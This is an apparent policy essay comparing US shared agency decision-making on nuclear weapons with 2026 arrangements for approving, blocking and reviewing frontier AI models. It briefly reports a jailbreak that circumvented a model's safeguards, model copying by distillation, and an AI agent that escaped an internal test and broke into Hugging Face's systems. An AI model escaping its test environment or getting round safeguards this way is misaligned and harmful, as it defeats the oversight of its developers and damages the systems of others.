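Suppose, for example, that a check costs 40 and that three agencies each lose 90 if none of them checks. Each agency then checks one time in three. If one agency skips the check, there is a four-in-nine chance that the other two skip it as well, so its expected loss is 40. This equals the cost of checking, so the agency gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Adding agencies makes a failure more likely here, even though no agency has less to lose.

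Unequal blame can solve the problem. If Defense would bear 60 of the 90 and the other two agencies 15 each, Defense would pay for the check itself. A lead agency that expects most of the blame may therefore behave much like a sole owner. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) studies a related remedy, declaring one person responsible for a team's work. But if the agencies can confuse the public by accusing each other, the total blame may shrink, and then even a lead agency has less reason to check.

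### Do people help less when others could?

Psychologists have tested a similar idea on individuals. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom, unable to see one another, heard what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed that only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who believed one other person could hear it, and to 31 per cent among those who believed four others could.

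These figures give the chance that each witness helps, but the victim needs only one of them to act. If two witnesses each help 62 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one helps is 86 per cent. With five witnesses who each help 31 per cent of the time, it is 84 per cent. The victim's chances would hardly have changed, because the extra witnesses almost made up for each one's lower willingness to help.

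Later research also suggests that a crowd is not necessarily dangerous for a victim. *The Bystander-Effect*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. It found that individuals were less likely to help when others were present, but that this effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present.

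The students in the experiment had no assigned duties, little time and no way to find out what the others were doing. Agencies have written duties and can telephone each other, which should make it harder for each to assume that another is dealing with a problem. But a company's quiet breach of a mitigation agreement, unlike a seizure, may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it. The experiment is therefore most relevant to tasks that nobody has assigned. It does little to explain cases like that of the Energy officials who openly left CFIUS agreements to other agencies because they lacked staff.

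### Is overlap a safeguard or an excuse?

If several agencies can catch the same mistake, a government might want more of them. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He pointed out that engineers add spare parts on purpose, so that a machine keeps working when one part fails, whereas reformers usually treat duplication as waste. If two independent inspectors each miss 10 per cent of faults, only 1 per cent will get past both.

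Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that people, unlike spare parts, know when they have a backup, so an inspector who counts on a colleague may look less carefully. If each inspector misses 10 per cent of faults when working alone but 32 per cent when working with a partner, the pair still misses about 10 per cent, no better than one inspector alone. The two may also miss the same faults, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Sagan was writing about guards at nuclear sites, where each new guard adds protection against outsiders but might also help them from inside.

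As with a shared veto, overlap works best when agencies make their mistakes independently. A government can encourage this independence by making each agency reach its own conclusion before it sees the others'.

Landau and Sagan both wrote about backups, where one success is enough. Agencies that share a decision often divide the work instead, so every part has to succeed. A missile, for example, is useless without its warhead. If one department makes the missile and another makes the warhead, and each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 64 per cent. Dividing the work this way provides no backup, and it can still be hard to tell whose fault a delay was.

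### Nuclear weapons without a joint plan

In 2000 Congress gave the Energy Department's warhead work to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a "semi-autonomous" agency within the department. Contractors run its laboratories and factories.

Congress later appointed a 12-member panel to examine how well this worked. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the nuclear forces. In the spring of 2014 they told senators, in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, that the "NNSA experiment" had failed. The existing weapons were still reliable, but the agency could not deliver new work on time or within budget.

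The panel found five main problems: inattention by national leaders, a confused division of power between the agency and the rest of the Energy Department, poor management, bad relations with the contractors, and too little cooperation with the Defense Department. Only the last was about sharing between the two departments. The chairmen said that the departments had no affordable joint plan for nuclear weapons and no adequate way of reaching one, and that Defense officials had stopped trusting the agency to refurbish warheads or modernise its buildings.

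The panel's complaints about accountability mostly concerned the Energy Department itself. Congress had given the agency its own headquarters staff for matters such as safety and security, but the department kept its own staff in those areas and still sent major decisions through them. Mies said that too many people could stop essential work, and that those responsible for doing it often found their decisions ignored or overturned. A field official quoted in the panel's final report complained of "no clear lines of appeal". Landau had defended a different kind of overlap. Here, each extra office could hold up work, and none had to answer for the delay.

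In *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Mies told a House committee in 2016 that the agency's partial independence had been unrealistic because no Cabinet secretary would willingly give up control of nuclear security. It took up over 40 per cent of the Energy Department's budget, and the Secretary had to certify personally to the President each year that the weapons were safe and would work. The panel wanted Congress to make the Secretary the clear owner of the mission, with a director serving at least six years to carry it out.

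Mies did not expect reorganisation to be enough. The panel had inherited about 50 earlier studies, many with similar findings, and it thought the agency's culture mattered more than its structure. Some members of Congress shared this doubt. Representative Mac Thornberry, who had helped create the agency, asked how anyone could legislate a change of culture or make leaders pay attention (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014, *Governance Panel to Congress*).

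The panel did praise one part of the agency as world class: Naval Reactors, which develops the reactors for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy and the Energy Department also share this work, but a single director runs it for both. Two departments can therefore share a demanding nuclear programme without the failures the panel found elsewhere.

### A council with few written rules

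The Nuclear Weapons Council was supposed to coordinate the two departments' work. In its 2015 audit, GAO found that the council followed most good practices for collaboration, including regular meetings and a long-term schedule that covered both warheads and missiles. But its written agreement dated from 1997 and did not explain the roles of the two supporting committees that do most of the daily work. Procedures changed when new people took over. Some officials said issues had reached the council before the committees had examined them properly, which caused delays. Others opposed writing down more rules because they wanted to stay flexible.

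The lack of rules mattered most for money. Congress told the council in 2013 to certify each year whether the nuclear agency's budget would meet the needs of the stockpile, but officials were confused about what certifying involved. The council responded with letters saying that the budget carried risks, which might grow if funding fell. Such letters would be hard to prove wrong afterwards. The agency's own budget experts generally did not attend the committees' meetings, although the Defense Department's did. Congress required budget officials to attend from December 2019, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

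GAO also left out its usual question about whether agencies judge individual officials on how well they collaborate. It decided that the question generally did not apply because the council's members have much broader jobs. That was reasonable for an audit, but it points to a gap in accountability. Each member answers to a department, and the council's work is a small part of what that department expects.

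### Better relations under the same structure

By 2020, relations had improved a good deal. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) describes interviews in which most officials from both departments called the relationship good or better. Some cautioned that no major disagreement had yet tested it.

Congress had not passed the legal changes that Augustine and Mies wanted, and the Defense and Energy Departments still divided the work as before. The main changes were in leadership, plans and money. In 2018 the Defense Secretary signed a Nuclear Posture Review that set goals for both departments. The head of the nuclear agency and the Defense under secretary who chaired the council spoke every week. The administration asked for a 25 per cent increase in the agency's 2021 budget. A 2016 Energy Department policy made line managers responsible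 for decisions about risk, which dealt with one of the panel's complaints without a new law.

Sharing was probably not the main cause of the trouble in 2014, since relations recovered so much while it continued. Still, departments find it easier to cooperate when budgets are growing, so the structure could cause trouble again when budgets shrink. Some friction also remained. One Defense manager thought the agency had been slow to report faulty capacitors in its refurbishment of the B61-12 bomb in 2019.

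The National Academies found that turnover and vacancies in the agency's top post also hinder accountability, a problem separate from shared decision-making. Administrators had served an average of 3.7 years, and the agency had gone without a confirmed administrator four times since 2002, for an average of 247 days. Large construction and warhead programmes often last longer than an administrator's average tenure, so the person who approves a plan may have left before anyone knows whether it worked.

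### The budget fight of 2020

That same year, the council told Congress that it could not certify the agency's budget because it had not received the details in time. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Weapons Council and Its Critical Role in Developing a Budget* (2020), the White House budget office had reportedly proposed about $2.5 billion less than the agency's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, wanted.

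Gordon-Hagerty and the council's Defense chair, Ellen Lord, both wanted more money for the agency, so the council's members were not deadlocked. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reports that leaked letters between the two helped persuade the White House and the Senate to provide the money. But sharing the review did contribute to the failed certification, because Defense officials needed to know whether the warheads would be ready for their missiles and depended on figures from outside their department.

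Members of Congress then proposed opposite solutions. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to require the Energy Secretary to change the agency's budget request by whatever amount the council thought necessary, but the full Senate removed the requirement. The House passed a bill that would have barred the departments from using the council to work on the agency's budget. Another House proposal would have made the two secretaries co-chairs of the council, to give the weapons "Cabinet-level visibility and accountability". The Heritage Foundation objected that the Energy Secretary could then veto purely military decisions, and that an extra layer of officials would slow everything down. It wanted the Defense Department to keep leading the council because the department is the agency's "customer" and has to field a working deterrent.

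Under the text of the law printed by CustomsMobile, if the council finds the agency's budget request inadequate, it must send the Energy Secretary a written description of what would be enough. The Defense Department therefore cannot rewrite the budget through the council, but if a lack of money delays a warhead, investigators can find out who asked for more and who refused.

Frank Klotz, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) until 2018, thought the Defense Department already had too much influence. The Energy Department has one of the six votes on the Nuclear Weapons Council. Klotz said this invited Defense officials "to constantly grade the NNSA's homework" while nobody reviewed the Defense Department's own work.

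The votes matter less than this suggests, because the council usually works by consensus and cannot give orders to either department. Klotz's point about one-sided checking is stronger. The Air Force's new Sentinel missile was due to enter service by May 2029 but is now expected in late 2033, according to the Arms Control Association. Its estimated cost has risen sharply, to $141 billion in 2020 dollars. A council that reviewed only the Energy Department's budget could have done little about the delay or the added cost.

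Congress accepted part of Klotz's argument in December 2025, when it allowed the council to review the armed services' plans and budgets too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the provision came from the Senate and that the House had no similar provision. The law did not change the council's membership, so most of the people reviewing the Defense Department's work will come from that department.

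The same law requires a first batch of nuclear cruise missiles for the navy by the end of September 2032. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* says that this is the Defense Department's duty and that the council will decide how many missiles are needed. The Arms Control Association says that the Defense Department and the nuclear agency must both provide them. These are short summaries of a long law, but they show how quickly it can become unclear who is responsible for what. A missed deadline would be obvious, but the public might not learn whether the missile or the warhead was late.

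### Sharing, money, contractors or neglect?

The nuclear agency's most expensive recent failures have been in construction. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 projects that together cost more than $30 billion. Among those already under way, total cost overruns rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays from 9 years to 30. Two buildings at a uranium plant account for about 80 per cent of the extra cost.

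GAO attributes the overruns mainly to poor management by the contractors who run the sites, poor work by their suppliers, and higher prices. It does not list disagreements with the Defense Department among the common causes. These explanations come from documents and officials at the agency that supervises the contractors, and those officials have a reason to blame the contractors. But supervision is the agency's job, so in this case, at least, it is clearly the one that should answer for the overruns.

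Money explains more of the earlier warhead delays. GAO's 2015 audit found that the estimated cost of one refurbishment had more than doubled since 2010, while Congress was limiting government spending. The council responded by postponing the first finished weapons in four programmes. A single department with the same budget would have faced much the same choice.

| Failure | Most likely causes | Would one department have avoided it? |
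|---|---|---|
| No joint plan in 2014 | Divided authority, inattentive leaders | Perhaps, if its leaders had paid attention |
| Duplicate reviews inside Energy | Two staffs with overlapping jobs | No, one department already contained both |
| Late warheads before 2015 | Spending limits, rising costs | Probably not |
| Uncertified budget in 2020 | Details reached the council too late | Probably |
| Construction overruns to 2025 | Contractors, suppliers, prices | Probably not |

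The departments have had to align schedules for more warhead programmes since the first of these failures. The council oversaw two refurbishments in 2008 and four in 2014, and in 2025 GAO counted seven warhead programmes that the agency was managing in coordination with Defense.

Some reformers still want to change the structure. In the 2026 opinion piece *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future*, Miller and Rose argue that the agency should leave the Energy Department and report directly to the President. They complain of "blurred accountability" and point out that defence makes up 76 per cent of the Energy Department's 2027 budget request. Franklin Miller sat on the Augustine-Mies panel, which unanimously preferred to keep the agency where it was. The National Academies also saw no clear benefit in moving it.

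Making the nuclear weapons agency independent of the Energy Department would end the department's duplicate reviews, and the President would know who was responsible for a late warhead. But the same contractors would still run the factories, and the agency would still have to match its work to the Defense Department's missiles. It would also have to argue for its budget without a Cabinet secretary's support.

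## How have US agencies divided decisions about AI models in 2026?

During 2026, the US government gradually divided decisions about powerful AI models among agencies. It has no joint council for these models like the one the Defense and Energy Departments have had for nuclear weapons since 1986. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need special attention, the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a model offline, and a task force under the intelligence director is considering what the government should do next. No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, but since June companies have had good reason to ask for it.

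### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to AI models that were already in use, apparently for the first time. On 12 June he wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its newly released Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

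Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The first letter had therefore apparently barred some Anthropic staff from using a model they had helped to build.

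Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that users should soon regain access to the models. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as only a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, so Anthropic may have accepted some conditions.

### Jailbreak or espionage?

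Public accounts of Commerce's reasons conflict. Reddie writes that an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, who feared that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. Hoefer, writing three days after the letter, names Mythos as the jailbroken model. He also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this with the company.

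Anthropic called the jailbreak a narrow misunderstanding and said that models already on the market could do the same things. One security researcher who had seen Amazon's work considered it defensive research. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

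A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to Chinese copying than to a jailbreak. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, so the obvious response is to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model from everyone. However, the ban does not prove that officials were mainly worried about China. Export law gave Commerce power only over foreign users, so officials who feared a jailbreak may have used the one legal tool they had.

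### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds Commerce gave.

The first was a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the letter's licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country, including Canada, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant.

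The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security and that an interagency process, including Defense, Energy and State, has identified. If that process had not identified Anthropic's models, Commerce skipped a step in the Act.

Even if Commerce could control the models, it still had to show that using one counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable's users type questions and read answers without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers that contain what it learned in training. In 2016 the Bureau said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside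 its export rules. The Harvard essay therefore calls Commerce's reading a "considerable stretch".

Commerce's best reply is that users can copy a model through "distillation", which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the regulations still exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

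The risk of distillation justifies restrictions better on safety grounds than on legal ones. It also supports a narrower rule than the one Commerce imposed, because copying a model this way takes a great many queries. A limit on heavy use might have addressed most of the risk without restricting light users such as the Toronto accountant.

Adding the models to the government's list of controlled items would have been a cleaner legal route. The Biden administration had written a category for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that contained it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the June letter on 23 June, arguing partly that the government may not restrict the models' answers because they are informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

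### What a joint review would have added

Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Defense, State and Energy review licence applications, whereas an is-informed letter creates the need for a licence. Kessler was probably right about the Bureau's usual procedure for such letters, although the 2018 Act may have required an earlier interagency step. The June 2026 draft House amendment on is-informed letters would have closed this gap.

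The NSA's opinion would have been the most useful addition. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, and ten days before the letter, President Trump had made the NSA's director responsible for judging the cyber capabilities of AI models. Kessler said the risk assessment came from another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reddie describes frenzied discussions within the administration, so other agencies may have had a say anyway. But no department had to put its view in writing, as Defense must when it objects to the export of a machine tool.

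Reviewers could also have asked whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than what attackers already had. According to Hoefer, a government might restrict only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it might restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first standard, because blocking a model achieves little if rival models offer the same help. The second standard is easier to apply and lets officials act before a dangerous capability has spread, but almost every leading model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. Commerce did not say which standard it had used.

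Someone might have pointed out early in a meeting that if Anthropic could not identify foreigners, the letter would also cut off Americans, including those using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The Defense Department would not have been a neutral reviewer, however. In March it had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, so a vote on the June letter would have given the department a second way to put pressure on the company.

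The ordinary timetable would also have been far too slow, since the departments can take until day 39 to comment on a licence application and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. A special review could have been quicker. Suppose there was an even chance that the models were safe, and that a review would have recognised safe models half the time and never cleared dangerous ones. Reviewing the models before sending the letter would then have avoided an average of 4.5 days of needless shutdown. A two-day review would also have left a dangerous model in use for an average of one extra day, so it would have been worthwhile unless a day of danger was more than 4.5 times as harmful as a day of needless shutdown. A 39-day review would have added an average of 19.5 days of danger.

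Commerce could have avoided this choice by sending the letter first and starting the two-day review immediately. On the same assumptions, this would have prevented an average of four days of needless shutdown, and no dangerous model would have stayed in use while officials talked. The need for speed is therefore a poor reason to skip consultation, though it is a good reason to act first.

Letters also appeal to officials because they require no review. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority vote. S&P Global reported in July that the Bureau had last added to the list in October 2025. It cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, which found that the Bureau had not gone so long without an addition since 2008. In June, the Bureau restricted an American company's newest products with one letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat,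 complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters rather than public rules that apply to everyone.

### The voluntary framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, before the dispute with Anthropic. The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a way of testing powerful models. They must consult the Commerce Department, among others.

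The first of the order's two main parts is a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and other Defense officials. The order does not mention Commerce at this step.

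The second is a voluntary arrangement. Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials then choose those partners together. The table shows how these powers relate to Commerce's.

| Decision | Who makes it | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is "covered" | NSA director, after consulting others | No, but the label carries no penalty |
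| Early access for the government | The developer | Yes |
| Testing at CAISI before release | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | Yes |
| Which partners get early access | The developer and officials together | Yes |
| Whether foreign users need a licence | Commerce | No |

The NSA can therefore designate a model but cannot stop its release. Commerce can stop foreigners, and in practice perhaps everyone, from using the model, but it has no formal say in which models are covered. If the NSA considered a model dangerous and Commerce officials disagreed, they could decline to write the letter, much as Commerce reportedly delayed action against Megaspeed. If only Commerce considered a model dangerous, it could act alone, as it may have done in June.

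CAISI makes the division less clear. It tests models before release under agreements with the major laboratories, sometimes with the models' safeguards removed, so CAISI and the NSA may now examine the same model. A second test is useful if the testers work independently, but the order does not specify what should happen if the two agencies reach different conclusions. Hoefer also points out that no published standard links CAISI's findings to any restriction.

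The framework is also narrow, because the order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

### Does a release need approval?

The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes the final text as explicitly forbidding this approach. That slightly overstates it, because the order does not prohibit licensing under another law, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. Commerce's June letter did not rely on the order, so the statement about licensing gave Anthropic no protection. Companies also cannot sue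 to enforce the order, because it creates no legal rights.

When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward under a voluntary system, Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already used the order's term "trusted partners" for the institutions he exempted. Under the order, a developer voluntarily helps choose its partners, but Anthropic had to negotiate over its list while both its models were switched off.

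By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether a participating company could share a model with foreign governments. Companies have no legal duty to get approval, but a company that goes ahead without it risks a letter like Anthropic's. An informal system lets officials respond quickly when models change. However, it gives a refused company no written decision to challenge, and if officials approve a dangerous model, there may be no signed record of who approved it.

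Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive; and Emil Michael, a Defense under secretary. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the Vice President, the Defense and Treasury Secretaries and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, among the other members. The list does not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had used the government's strongest power over AI models four months earlier.

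Clayton, who has no vote on CFIUS, has more power here because he also leads the discussion of how to respond to a threat. Michael's role is awkward because he wrote the memo that the Defense Department used to label Anthropic a risk, and he is now designing the system through which Anthropic and other laboratories will report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents to the government.

The task force's main duty is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It does not decide individual cases, so it is not a hybrid review body. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the period began when the members adopted their charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members asked the President's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biological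 risks and control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

Even so, the task force has started to tell companies what to do. Its leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate late incident reports. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline's legal force is doubtful. Trump and AI executives signed an accord in September, but Trump describes it as "morally binding", which suggests that a court could not enforce it. A company that ignored the deadline would probably worry more about another letter from Commerce than about a court, though Commerce would have to explain how hiring an auditor relates to exports.

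### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA also called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

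The two companies replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

Neither the June order nor export law clearly covered this request, because it was about research. The NSA has two jobs that can conflict here. Protecting American systems gives it a reason to keep a weakness secret until engineers can repair it, while breaking foreign codes gives it a reason to keep the weakness secret for longer. The call for better standards suggests that protection was at least part of the motive, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

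A joint decision would have given more weight to the people who must repair the systems. Commerce's standards institute sets the cryptographic standards that civilian agencies use, so it needs to know what is broken. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) made a related argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay within a few laboratories or one country.

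### Who could block a model under the new bills?

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these improvised arrangements with a statute. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan that became the draft SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, first introduced in July. All three would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. An earlier bill from Representative Ted Lieu would instead give an emergency power to Homeland Security, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

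| Proposal | Who could block a model | Likely default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Commerce Secretary | Release, if the model meets federal standards |
| MONITOR | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER | Commerce | Release |
| Lieu's bill | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | Model stays in use |

The bills differ most in where the evidence for a decision would come from. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to check models. The July text of FRONTIER also required a written reason for an emergency order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", or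 provisionally on a preliminary determination. The jailbreak of June 2026 might not have met that standard, especially if other models could already give the same help.

The July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have had officials weigh benefits against risk, since it defines acceptable safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Security agencies can help estimate the risk but know much less about the benefits, which may be one reason to give the decision to Commerce. The advocacy group ARI objected that this version let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill lets the government block dangerous models but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

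Hashim and colleagues describe no vote for Defense, State or the NSA in any of the three Commerce bills, and no committee to settle disputes between departments. If the final laws followed this pattern, the Commerce Secretary's decision would stand over the NSA director's objections unless the President intervened. The agencies could not deadlock, and Commerce would clearly be responsible for a bad release. But Commerce also promotes American industry, and nobody could formally appeal if it cleared a model too readily.

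The default outcome would then matter a great deal. Under MONITOR, a model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing, so developers would press for quick decisions and delay would not release a dangerous model. Under FRONTIER, and probably under SAFE AI for models that met the standards, a Commerce Secretary who preferred a release could allow it by doing nothing, even if every security agency wanted to block it.

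If Congress passed Lieu's bill and any of the others, two departments would have the power to stop a model. Homeland Security could shut down a model that Commerce had approved, and the public descriptions of the bills do not specify whose decision would stand.

None of this would replace the June arrangements soon. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

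## Which AI decisions are most exposed, and which rules would help?

The AI bills before Congress mainly address who could block a model. Officials will also have to decide when a blocked model may come back, whether its weights may leave the country, and who was at fault after an accident. A rule that helps with one of these decisions can do harm in another.

### Five decisions compared

How badly shared control can go wrong depends largely on how much time officials have, whether they can undo a mistake, what happens if they do nothing, and how much of the evidence is secret. The table compares five decisions on these features. No study has measured how shared control affects AI decisions, so the last column is a judgement based on the theory and the record of older review bodies.

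| Decision | Time available | Can officials undo it? | If nobody decides | Secret evidence? | Greatest threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | Weeks | Yes, unless anyone can download the model | Model goes out | Some | Weak compromise |
| Order an emergency halt | Hours | Yes | Model keeps running | Often | Deadlock |
| Lift a halt | Days | Yes | Model usually stays off | Often | Deadlock |
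| License an export of weights | Weeks or months | No | No export, if a licence is required | Some | Pretextual veto |
| Investigate an incident | Months | Yes, if the records survive | No finding | Mostly held by the company | Diffused responsibility |

A model is now released unless someone stops it, so the agency least worried about a release has the advantage, as Commerce did in the Harlan case. The likely failure is that the conditions on a release will be too weak to be worth having. Companies' fear of another letter from Commerce gives cautious officials some leverage. The MONITOR Act would give them much more, because no model could be released without approval, but deadlock would then become the bigger worry.

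Deadlock does the most damage in an emergency, when a dangerous model keeps running while the agencies argue. A mistaken halt is usually easier to repair, since the company can switch the model back on.

Once a model is off, though, the halt becomes the existing policy, and Scharpf's joint-decision trap applies if every agency must agree to lift it. Few officials expect to be blamed for keeping a useful model switched off. A company losing customers every day also can't easily refuse unrelated demands, so a pretextual veto is nearly as great a risk here as deadlock.

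Nobody can recall model weights after a foreign buyer has copied them. Officials therefore always have a respectable reason to refuse an export, and a refusal meant to protect an American competitor or win a concession in trade talks would look the same as a cautious one. Money has already been a factor in the licences for Nvidia's chips. Weights have no standing licence requirement, but the Commerce Department could impose one by letter.

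By the time an incident happens, the developer, an outside auditor, the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI and the NSA may all have examined the model, and each can say the others were responsible. Responsibility can be even less clear when nobody outside the company has seen the model. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Roll Call reports that the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model OpenAI had not yet released, and that it had escaped from an internal test.

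### Forty-nine days and four models

Under the export licensing rules, the reviewing departments have 30 days to make their recommendations. The Operating Committee's chair then takes an average of 14 days to decide, according to BIS, and a department that disagrees has five days to appeal. That makes 49 days before anyone hears a first appeal, not counting BIS's initial check.

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks of autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each model had needed a licence, the departments might not have started debating the first by the time the fourth was ready.

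Shorter reviews would also overlap. At Google's pace of four models every seven weeks, 30-day reviews would leave about two of its models under review at any time. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that earlier drafts of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days of early access, which would have meant about seven Google models under review at once. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and warns that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. If all five released models as fast as Google, CAISI would be reviewing about 12 at once with 30-day reviews and 37 with 90-day ones.

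The real burden should be smaller, because many releases are minor updates. Gemini 4 Neon, the last of Google's four, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point more than the model before it. Officials could approve minor updates quickly and save the full review for models with new dangerous abilities. They would still need a quick test to tell the two apart, since a model that is only slightly better overall could be much better at hacking.

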